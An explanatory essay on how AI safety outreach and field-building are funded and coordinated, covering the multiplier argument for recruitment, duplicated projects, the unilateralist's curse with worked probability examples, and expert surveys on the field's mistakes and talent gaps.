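# How AI safety outreach and field-building is coordinated, and how it can do harm

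## What outreach and field-building are, and who runs and funds them

AI safety is work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It includes technical research, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and non-technical work, such as drafting laws. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The field is young and small. A fair number of its members recruit and train other people, run groups and conferences, and try to alert the public, rather than do research or policy work.

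Field-building increases the number of people working on AI safety, improves their skills or connects them with one another. Some funders call it "capacity-building". Outreach means telling people outside the field about AI risk, including students, researchers, officials and the general public. The two can overlap. A video that warns a million viewers about AI risk is outreach, and it also becomes field-building if a few of them move into AI safety jobs.

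### The main forms

Most of the forms appear in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice. One or two examples of each:

- Content: *AI 2027*, an online scenario of how AI might overtake human control within a few years, reached a large audience and is often a reader's first contact with the subject.
- University and city groups: Harvard's AI Safety Student Team runs reading groups and retreats. In London, LISA offers a shared workspace where people in the field meet.
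- Training programmes: BlueDot Impact teaches courses for newcomers, and MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors.
- Events: FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, holds workshops where researchers meet and start projects together.
- Briefings for officials: ControlAI, a British advocacy group, meets members of parliament to explain the risk of extinction from AI.
- Public campaigns: PauseAI organises protests and lobbying for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems.

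One person often passes through several of these organisations. Asya Bergal's *The Case for AI Safety Capacity-Building Work* (2026) includes accounts from people in the field, including a researcher named Adam. He joined the Harvard group's reading course as a student, met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of the group's retreats, applied to MATS, did the programme at Redwood Research, and took time off university to stay there. The Harvard group and MATS could each fairly count him as a success, so adding up successes across organisations would count some people twice.

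### How large the field is

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI* estimated about 400 in January 2023, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. The width of that interval suggests how rough all these numbers are.

The 2025 figure comes from listing every organisation known to work on AI safety, estimating how many full-time staff each one has on it, and adding up the estimates. The total was about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same method gave 300 and 100 in 2022, so the technical side doubled in three years while the non-technical side grew fivefold. The count is probably too low. It includes some staff at broad institutes who work on other things,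 but it misses many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety problems without using the label.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026, but the number of trainees suggests it would be higher. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that around 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only about 300 through other kinds of fellowship. The estimate comes from Kairos, which supports university groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The 2026 research fellows alone would outnumber everyone in the 2025 count, though it is unclear how many of them will find work in the field.

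### The link with effective altruism

Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) traces the movement to Oxford in the 2010s, where an interest in rational philanthropy widened into concern about any threat to humanity's long-term survival. Effective altruists choose causes by asking how important, tractable and neglected they are. AI risk, which almost nobody was working on, looked strong by these criteria. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) concludes that AI safety would probably not exist in its present form without that judgement.

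AI safety and effective altruism still overlap heavily, but they are distinct. Frazier points out that AI safety has no membership procedure, and he describes people from law, biology, journalism and the AI industry drawn together by shared concerns. Some had no contact with effective altruism before joining. Others now keep their distance from it, partly because Sam Bankman-Fried, once one of its main backers, went to prison for fraud.

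### Who pays

The dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Since 2014, it has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

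Bergal works on its capacity-building team. The team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's grantmaking capacity on AI, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. She names as its biggest grantees:

- MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and LISA
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences
- Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI
- 80,000 Hours
- FAR.AI's events
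- a number of university groups.

For comparison, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its combined 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million. The two sums may not cover exactly the same grants, but funding has clearly grown. Coefficient staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expect to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI work of all kinds in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders.

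Other funders include Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project, which make or arrange grants and advise wealthy donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest, also lists AISTOF, a fund that makes some of its grants through the platform Manifund. According to the digest, some money appears in it twice because funders give to one another. Good Ventures probably still provides more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

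Coefficient Giving regards this as a weakness. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it appealed for new donors and, in a passage quoted by Transformer, asked them to "correct our blind spots". Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of withholding money from her group to serve the interests of Anthropic, the AI company in which Moskovitz was an early investor. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

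The concentration of funding also affects what is published about field-building. Bergal's team funds field-building, 80,000 Hours does it with that team's money, and Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. These sources are often candid and the facts they report are useful, but most of the published case for field-building comes from people with a stake in it.

Anthropic's staff may soon change how the field is funded. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price, about fourteen times what Coefficient has ever directed. Anthropic also matches share donations by its 5,300 employees, many of whom cannot sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027.

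It is unclear how much of this money will reach AI safety. The founders' pledges are not legally enforceable, and the money could just as easily go to other causes, such as malaria nets. Anthropic's staff have close ties to effective altruism. By Transformer's count, nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Transformer expects donors from Anthropic to favour research, model testing and moderate policy work over groups that want to stop AI development. Some recipients would also face a conflict of interest, which is why METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities,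 refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

### The multiplier argument

The usual reason for spending so much on recruitment is the multiplier argument. In Bergal's simple version, you can spend a little time doing research or policy work yourself, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their life. If you succeed, you nearly double your lifetime impact, because you add a whole career and give up only a little of your own work.

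A little algebra shows how low the bar is. Suppose recruiting takes up a fraction *t* of your career, the friend's career would be worth *q* times yours, and *p* is the chance that your effort makes the difference. Then recruiting beats direct work whenever

*p* × *q* > *t*.

For one month of a forty-year career, *t* is 1/480. If the friend is equally able (*q* = 1), a chance *p* of just over 0.2% is enough. But *p* depends on what would have happened without you, so it is zero if the friend was going to join anyway.

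Bergal says the argument depends on two premises. The first concerns the value of the direct work that the recruiter gives up, since an exceptional researcher loses more by organising retreats than an average one does. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with recruiting, and offers her own and her colleagues' intuitions. The second premise, for which she has data, is that people as talented as the recruiter can be persuaded at reasonable cost.

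In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name, unprompted, the four main influences on their careers. Sixty per cent listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter listed a university group, 20% listed 80,000 Hours and 12% listed an effective altruism conference. This is decent evidence that organised efforts reach the people who end up in the field. It is much weaker evidence about *p*, because the team surveyed only people who had joined or looked likely to, and something can influence a career without deciding it. A former grantee whom Bergal quotes said he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but the programmes made him useful much sooner.

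80,000 Hours gives a larger example. BlueDot Impact has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that if BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also odd, because it would be most of the field as counted in 2025. Either the field is much larger than that count, or BlueDot defines AI safety roles broadly, or nearly everyone in the field takes its courses at some point, including people who would have joined anyway.

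Still, the conclusion holds even under fairly sceptical assumptions. If the figure were 1% instead of 10%, BlueDot would have added ten careers for at most 35 staff-years of work, which is less than one full career. Counting volunteers' and students' time would increase that total, though probably not by enough to reverse the result.

Two other objections are stronger. The first is that careers may be short. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter who expects AI to surpass top human experts by 2028 would already put less effort into recruiting beginners, because AI may do the research better before they are ready. Another replied that little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that able newcomers with AI tools can contribute without five years of experience.

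The more serious objection is that the work itself might be harmful, in which case recruiting more people multiplies the harm. 80,000 Hours says that anyone who thinks most current AI safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid field-building. Some critics say the field has sped up AI progress by advertising AI's economic potential, or made political agreement harder by tying the subject to liberal politics. Individual projects can also go wrong in more ordinary ways, such as by putting off the capable people they most want to attract. Both 80,000 Hours and Bergal think the good has clearly outweighed the bad, though Bergal calls this her personal best guess and doesn't address most of the counterarguments.

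### Nobody is in charge

No organisation assigns tasks in this field or approves projects before they start. MATS, for example, began as a part-time project by Stanford students. Coefficient can decline to fund a project, but it cannot stop a group that has volunteers or another donor.

Even where Coefficient does fund work, it has mostly chosen among the proposals it receives. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* estimates that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. One example is policy work in many important countries. Coefficient's staff have since closed an open call for proposals to spend more time looking for founders themselves. A few organizations try to keep projects informed about one another, but they have no authority over the projects.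 As a result, the field can train 2,000 research fellows in a year and still have nobody doing policy work in a country that needs it.

This arrangement raises the questions of how much work independent projects waste by making the same thing for the same audience, and how often a project does more harm than good.

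## Why independent projects overlap, and why harmful ones go ahead

Careful groups can still duplicate one another's work. Finding out what everyone else is doing takes time, and the time needed grows faster than the field does. Among 20 groups there are 190 pairs that might need to compare plans, and among 40 groups there are 780. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by 80,000 Hours, lists this among the drawbacks of growth, because each person who joins a field requires the others to spend time coordinating. Even a founder who searches thoroughly will miss projects that others have planned but not yet announced.

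Newcomers also tend to notice the same gaps, such as a missing course or directory, because they have read the same introductions and run into the same obstacles. There is similar duplication in mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to understand what happens inside AI models. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, academics who study language processing complain that new trainees in the field pay little attention to mainstream conferences and so "reinvent" existing methods.

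Incentives also encourage overlap. A founder usually gets more credit and freedom by running an organisation than by joining someone else's, and a funder may prefer to start a programme rather than be the fifth donor to an old one. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers quoted in Transformer, explain part of interpretability's popularity this way: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

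### How much overlap to expect

Chance would produce plenty of overlap even without fashions or incentives. Suppose 20 groups each pick one of 30 equally attractive projects, without knowing what the others have picked. Any one group leaves a given project alone with probability 29/30, so all 20 leave it alone with probability (29/30)²⁰, or about 51%. With *n* groups and *M* projects, the expected number of projects that somebody starts is

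*M* × (1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ).

Here that comes to about 15. The other 5 efforts are duplicates, and 15 projects worth doing have nobody working on them.

The share of duplicated work rises as more groups join. With 40 groups, about 22 projects get started and 18 efforts are duplicates, so the extra 20 groups add seven or eight new projects and more than twelve duplicates. Duplication also rises when some projects look more obvious than others. If five of the 30 projects attract half of all choices, 20 groups start only about 13. If those groups compare notes beforehand, they can start as many as 20. Nobody knows how many worthwhile projects there are, so these numbers are not an estimate for AI safety, but they show that a quarter of all efforts can be duplicates even when everyone chooses sensibly.

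A duplicate project can still be useful because the first attempt may fail. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, a second one adds 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points, to the chance that the project gets done. A first attempt at an untouched project with the same odds would add 30 points, so the duplicate is the better choice if its project is more than 1.43 times as valuable as the best untouched one. A third attempt adds about 15 points. Duplicating easy work helps much less, since a second attempt adds only 9 points if each succeeds 90% of the time. A duplicate also helps less if both attempts would fail for the same reason.

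Overlap is less wasteful when one provider can't serve everyone. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that fellowships and courses attract far more applicants than they can accept, so a second, similar programme can teach people the first turned away. Dalton and Vollmer (2018), in a conference talk on avoiding accidental harm, also point out that when local groups try different approaches, everyone can learn which ones work.

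Fear of overlap also causes losses. 80,000 Hours has heard from several people who decided not to start a local group because one already existed, but the existing group then became inactive. It also says that its early announcement that it would research careers delayed others in effective altruism from starting a similar project. A weak project can therefore be worse than none if it keeps a better one from starting. The guide compares this to a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian, with the result that a passer-by doesn't call an ambulance.

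### The unilateralist's curse

Other projects do harm more directly, and independence makes them more likely to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any one of several groups can act alone, the group with the most favourable opinion of a project decides for everyone. Harmful projects therefore go ahead too often, even if every group means well and none is biased. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s, and only one had to choose to do it. The grazier Thomas Austin released some, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

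In the paper's model, a project has a true value *V*, which is the same whoever carries it out. Each of *N* groups estimates *V* with a random error and launches the project if its estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the project is harmful, so that *V* is negative, each group correctly holds back with probability *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them launches it is

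1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

If a project is worth −1 and five groups estimate its value with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each group has a 16% chance of launching it, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. With 20 groups, that chance rises to 97%. The opposite mistake is rare. If the project is worth +1, the chance that all five groups wrongly hold back is about one in 10,000.

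Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder is probably the one who most overestimated the item's value. As the number of estimates rises, their average tends to become more accurate, but the highest estimate gets further above the true value.

The model fits small projects best, because nobody needs permission to set up a website or a reading group. Larger projects need money and staff, and Dalton and Vollmer note that potential funders and recruits provide a "sanity check". But the same arithmetic applies to funders. A single funder with the errors above would back the harmful project 16% of the time and reject the good one just as often. With five independent funders, the good project almost always finds a backer, but the harmful one finds a backer 58% of the time. Coefficient Giving wants more donors to correct its blind spots, but adding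 them would lead to more harmful projects being funded as well as more good ones.

### Rules for deciding together

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which groups that act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the unilateralist's curse no longer produces too many projects on average. They suggest several ways to do this.

Groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but only if they know about one another, and they often still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the risky act. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also argues, in *Group Judgments* (2005), that deliberating groups tend to amplify individual errors and give members reasons to conceal what they know. He prefers information markets, in which people bet on outcomes.

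A group can also lower its own estimate, as a careful bidder lowers a bid. Its decision matters only if all the others have declined, and their refusal is evidence that the project is bad. In the paper's model, where true values vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two groups should each launch only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four groups only if it exceeds 1. With four groups, the higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody launches a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. The groups don't have to talk to each other, but each needs to know roughly how many others there are and how reliable they are.

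*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* extends this with a model in which each group has only a favourable or unfavourable impression of a project. Suppose there are 15 groups and each impression is right 75% of the time. If every group follows its own impression, a harmful project goes ahead 99% of the time. Perfectly rational groups that cannot communicate would randomise, acting on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time. A harmful project would then go ahead 43% of the time, but the groups would also miss a good one 18% of the time. If they can communicate and decide by majority vote, they make either mistake less than 2% of the time.

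Finally, groups can keep their own opinions and defer only in what they do. Any rule that picks who decides regardless of how optimistic they are would remove the bias. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person decide, but its serious suggestions are to defer to existing laws and institutions or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each group can defer to the result it would expect from one. American microbiologists agreed on a similar restraint in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could settle safety guidelines the next year.

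The number of approvals that a rule requires makes a large difference. For five groups with the same independent errors as before:

| Approvals needed | Chance of launching a project worth −1 | Chance of launching a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act) | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 42% |

If every group must agree before a project goes ahead, the most pessimistic group decides. When good and bad projects are equally common, this rule does exactly as well as letting any group act alone. Both yield an average value of 0.21 per proposal, compared with 0.47 for a majority vote and 0.50 for perfect knowledge.

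Stricter rules make sense when a bad project does more harm than a good one does good. If groups misjudge projects as often as before, requiring four approvals beats a simple majority once the harm is about five times the good. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when the harm is about 150 times the good. Someone who thinks a mistake could raise the risk of human extinction might accept that ratio for a few projects, but it is hard to believe for an ordinary course or newsletter.

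It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to carry out a project may favour it, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means. Such a vote also leaves out everyone else the project would affect.

### When groups make the same mistakes

All these figures assume independent errors. If the five groups make exactly the same error, they behave like one group, and the harmful project goes ahead 16% of the time under every rule in the table. An intermediate case is more realistic. If the groups' errors have a correlation of 0.5, at least one group launches the project 41% of the time, and a majority approves it 11% of the time. Shared errors make lone launches somewhat rarer, but they also make voting less useful, because a vote then cuts the risk by a factor of about four instead of nearly twenty.

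A shared bias is worse. If every group overrates projects by 1, a project worth −1 looks neutral on average, so each group approves it half the time, and a majority of groups also approves it half the time.

AI safety has several likely sources of shared error. Transformer describes funders and researchers who work, live and socialise together in a few parts of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and rely on the same small circle of donors. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some subject from a single guru. Anything the guru supports then has a large majority behind it, although only one person has thought about it.

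Complete agreement among reviewers can even be a warning sign. *When consensus acquits* models a panel of judges who might all be deferring to one dominant member, and the same reasoning applies to project reviews. Suppose five reviewers have a 10% chance of all following a dominant funder who approves everything, and otherwise judge independently, with the errors used above. If a project was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, a 4–1 vote in favour raises the probability that it is good to 99%, while a 5–0 vote raises it to only 83%, slightly less than a 3–2 vote does.

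### How projects do harm

A value of −1 can stand for many kinds of damage. *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* and Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, cover much of the range, and 80,000 Hours describes some of the same mechanisms. The main ones are:

- Speeding up capabilities work: a course makes AI research look exciting and teaches the skills for it, and some graduates go on to make AI systems more powerful.
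- Misrepresenting ideas: a careful message loses detail each time someone repeats it, until people act on a version that the original speaker would reject.
- Alienating possible allies: a naive pitch puts off an official or donor, who then refuses to meet the next, better-prepared group.
- Empowering bad actors: a public warning about a dangerous technology reaches someone who wants to misuse it and hadn't thought of it.
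- Polarisation: a campaign ties the subject to one political party, and the other party comes to oppose safety laws that it might have accepted.
- False reassurance: weak safety work lets a company or government claim that it has the problem in hand, so pressure for stronger measures fades.
- Lower standards of reasoning: a field grows faster than its experienced members can teach, nobody challenges weak arguments, and worse projects win support.

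Neither list includes an estimate of how often these harms occur, but some people with long experience take them very seriously. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in. Karnofsky still expects the odds that his work does good to move closer to 50% as we learn more about all the relevant considerations. He says he has to live with the possibility that his overall effect will be negative.

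The danger varies by field. 80,000 Hours regards global health as fairly safe, because the field is large and respected and people working in it can often measure their success. 80,000 Hours thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends, because outsiders dispute whether the problem is real, the field has no settled reputation, and results are hard to measure. Much of the work also involves groups with conflicting interests, any of which could use one project's mistake against everyone else.

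### Which harms last

Some of this damage is temporary. A researcher can retract a mistaken paper, and when a group wastes a grant, the field usually loses only that money and some time. But the time can be valuable. Dalton and Vollmer recall that senior staff at larger groups spent many hours trying to talk an organisation with spammy marketing out of doing harm.

Other damage is hard to undo. Nobody can recall dangerous information after publishing it. First impressions last because most people give a new field only a moment's attention and journalists draw on earlier journalists' work. A group's early statements also attract people who agree with them, which makes a later change of direction harder. 80,000 Hours, for example, says it once promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) partly because the idea brought easy publicity. It has since said several times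 that most people should not do this, but many still think it is the organisation's main advice. The guide also counts rapid growth as hard to reverse, since shrinking means firing people.

The distinction affects how much checking a project needs. In the five-group example, where good and bad projects are equally common, requiring a majority vote instead of letting each group act freely adds 0.26 to the average value of a proposal. But if the groups can stop a harmful project after it has done a tenth of its damage, the vote adds only 0.01, which is hardly enough to justify holding it.

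### The case against deference

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most obvious objection to the principle of conformity, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist’s "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on these concessions and argues that dissenters already risk losing friends, funding and promotion, so a general rule of deference would just slow progress further.

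The 2016 paper replies that people may remember bold successes better than bold failures, or that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. If the second is true, the principle helps only where the old conformity is gone. The 2013 version warns that where that conformity persists, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

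Both conditions seem to exist in AI safety. Anyone can start a blog or a protest group without asking permission, but people who depend on one dominant funder have good reason not to contradict it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He says the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. In field-building, a dull reading group will lose its members and close, but a campaign that turns a political party against AI safety may never face a later test that could stop it.

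The model also assumes that all the groups want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. But some of Schmied's worries are about values, such as whether a takeover by humans would be worse than a takeover by AI. A vote among people who disagree about that shows which view is more popular, but may not reveal any error. Another commenter on the "Mostly Good" post thinks effective altruists fit the model better than most people because similar values brought them together. But that similarity also makes shared mistakes more likely.

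The groupthink objection applies to coordination meant to reduce overlap as much as to coordination meant to prevent harm. A shared ranking of priorities would help 20 groups avoid duplicating one another, but if the ranking is wrong, they will all miss the best projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, better coordination around the same priorities would have made the mistake larger.

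One commenter suggests that people form their own opinions freely but rely on many people's opinions when they make important choices. This would keep people's errors more independent, which makes combining their opinions more useful. It is hard in practice because the social pressure that stops people from acting alone can also stop them from saying that they disagree. Warnings about harm may also influence the wrong people. 80,000 Hours expects that cautious readers, who need its advice least, are the most likely to follow it. When cautious founders give up, people who were never worried run a larger share of the field's projects.

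## What organisers report about duplicated work, and what they have tried against it

Organisers often complain that AI safety groups repeat one another's work, but they rarely name the projects, and nobody seems to have measured how common the duplication is. Proposals for reforming the field tend to mention it in a single line, alongside scattered infrastructure and the lack of a shared plan. The more specific complaints are about not knowing what others are doing. The researcher Eli Tyre has argued that most new AI safety researchers go over old ideas without realising it. People who want to start a project have to piece together advice from Slack, Facebook, Twitter, private conversations and the comment sections of several forums, and one credible person may praise the kind of project that another condemns.

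Researchers and field-builders in Europe founded the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) in 2023 because groups there had so little contact with one another. Such isolation doesn't always lead to waste. If groups in Prague and Lisbon unknowingly run the same reading course, they lose little, because few students would travel between the two cities. But they waste effort if each writes its own curriculum when one would have served both.

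Emily Marais describes building a personal tracker for all the tasks involved in moving into AI safety, then coming across someone else who had drawn up a curriculum. Marais suggested a call because the two had "taken different approaches to the same problem". They probably lost little by working separately, and each may have had something to learn from the other's version.

### Where projects look alike

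Directories meant to prevent duplicated work are among the clearest examples of it. In 2023 volunteers published a map of the field's organisations, and the post announcing it, *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, also linked to three separate sites for training programmes, videos and communities. Other people made an interactive map of AI governance and a mind map of effective altruist organisations, which linked to "many other lists of orgs". ENAIS was meanwhile asking Europeans to add themselves to its own map and database. In the spring of 2026 MATS paid a contractor to spend several weeks compiling another list of every AI safety organisation, this one with estimates of staff and spending.

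The field of incubators, which help founders start organisations, also looks crowded. Kairos (2026) names Catalyze, Halcyon and BlueDot Impact among the organisations that already run one, and plans to open its own in early 2027. It thinks existing incubators give too little support to non-technical projects whose founders know the field well. That may be right, but anyone starting a similar programme could claim to fill a gap, and Kairos doesn't say how many of these founders other incubators have turned away.

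Several funders also offer small, fast grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, a training organisation that began making quick grants in 2026, and Manifund, where independent grantmakers can approve a grant within days. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) announces another $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. If one funder wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can still apply to another.

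These cases don't show how common duplicated work is. Two incubators duplicate work only if they serve the same founders and neither chose to compete with the other. Measuring the rate would require recording each project's audience and starting date, then asking its founders which other projects they knew about at the time. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026) shows why even the first step is difficult. Many websites were made by someone who got excited one weekend and then did nothing more. Some people held senior positions at several organisations, so a headcount would include them more than once. Other organisations spend only part of their budget on AI.

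### What experts said when asked

If duplication were among the field's worst problems, experts would probably mention it when asked what was going wrong. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism helped to organise the Meta Coordination Forum. They sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 19 answered. Of those 19, eleven worked on governance and eleven on technical problems, with three doing both.

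The organisers asked the experts what was going badly and why projects were failing. The answers included unhelpful research, slow progress on testing models, the speed of the AI companies, the slowness of Congress, too much funding and too little time, but not duplicated work. If one expert in five would have mentioned duplication unprompted, the chance that none of the 19 did so would be about 1%. If only one in ten would have, it would be 14%. This calculation assumes a random sample, but the organisers picked people whom the Centre's staff knew, and those people filled in the survey quickly. Someone who complained about "unhelpful research" may also have had repetition in mind. The result is still some evidence that few of these experts considered duplication a leading problem.

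The same experts wanted more of the existing kinds of infrastructure, including courses, events, explainers and offices. They also wanted outreach to senior professionals, and a journal or a better online forum for research. Justen and colleagues compare the result to a brainstorm, because nobody rated anyone else's suggestions, so it is unclear whether those who asked for courses disliked the existing ones, found them too small or hadn't heard of them.

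Some overlap was deliberate. A majority of the experts wanted separate effective altruism and AI safety groups at the top 20 universities, although the two would recruit many of the same students. They were less sure about separate groups at the top 100 universities, or about opening AI safety offices in cities that already had an effective altruism office. A second student group costs more, but it can attract people who would never attend an effective altruism meeting.

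*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean sought people who were senior, easy to reach, and varied in opinion and background. All took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early organisation that many of the interviewees criticised.

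Interviewees were asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, McLean sorts their answers into themes, and duplicated work is not one of them. Nine people thought the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, eight found it too insular, six thought it communicated badly, and four said that people in the field don't think enough for themselves. These counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview.

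Several of these experts worried that the field had too much internal agreement and too little contact with people outside it. Two wanted closer ties with academia, partly because research that appears only on the field's own forums gets less review. Groups such as MIRI kept results secret, partly for fear of helping companies build more powerful AI. The researcher Ajeya Cotra criticised this because secret work gets little feedback. Secrecy also makes it hard for other researchers to avoid repeating the work.

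Both surveys were done when the field was much smaller. Overlap tends to rise with the number of groups, so experts might answer differently today.

### Crowded roles and empty ones

The evidence from 2026 is stronger on gaps than on duplication. More than 20 fellowships now train people for AI safety research, compared with about seven for all other kinds of AI safety work. Hiring organisations report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A vacancy for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applications, but no more than five that meet the core requirements. These figures come from the experience of a few groups, but the difference is large.

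In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest shortage was now of "generalists", people who can run programmes, manage staff and start organisations, rather than of researchers. According to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline*, there may be plenty of motivated junior generalists, and the field mainly lacks people with years of experience. Experienced people do apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next* draws on 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and operations, who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

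Leaders in the field also think other areas need extra resources more than technical safety research does. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* surveyed 59 people at an invitation-only summit in 2026. Each could pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and the most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, lobbying of companies, and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth of 14.

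The experts who answered the 2023 survey had already asked for senior researchers, policymakers and security specialists, but the field was still short of experienced people three years later. One reason may be that a research fellowship gives a young person a recognised credential and an obvious next step, while someone who wants to manage projects has neither. Employers also rely heavily on personal referrals, which a lawyer from outside the field is unlikely to have.

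Field-builders responded to Kairos's argument. Kairos and Constellation started a residency for generalists, MATS announced a track for founders and field-builders, and another group piloted a programme called Gen Stream. If every training organisation reacts to the same article, this area could become crowded too. That seems unlikely to happen soon, as the residency planned for only 15 to 30 people.

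### The case for more organisations doing similar work

Marius Hobbhahn defends some overlap in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He had recently started Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and admits that this makes him biased. He says that joining an existing organisation is normally wiser than starting one, but argues that AI safety had far more capable applicants than jobs and that existing employers couldn't grow fast enough to hire them.

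He guesses that the field had between two and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure is for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He bases this on applications he had seen and on people he knew whom other organisations had rejected. He has no formal method, and says he would love someone to do the estimate properly.

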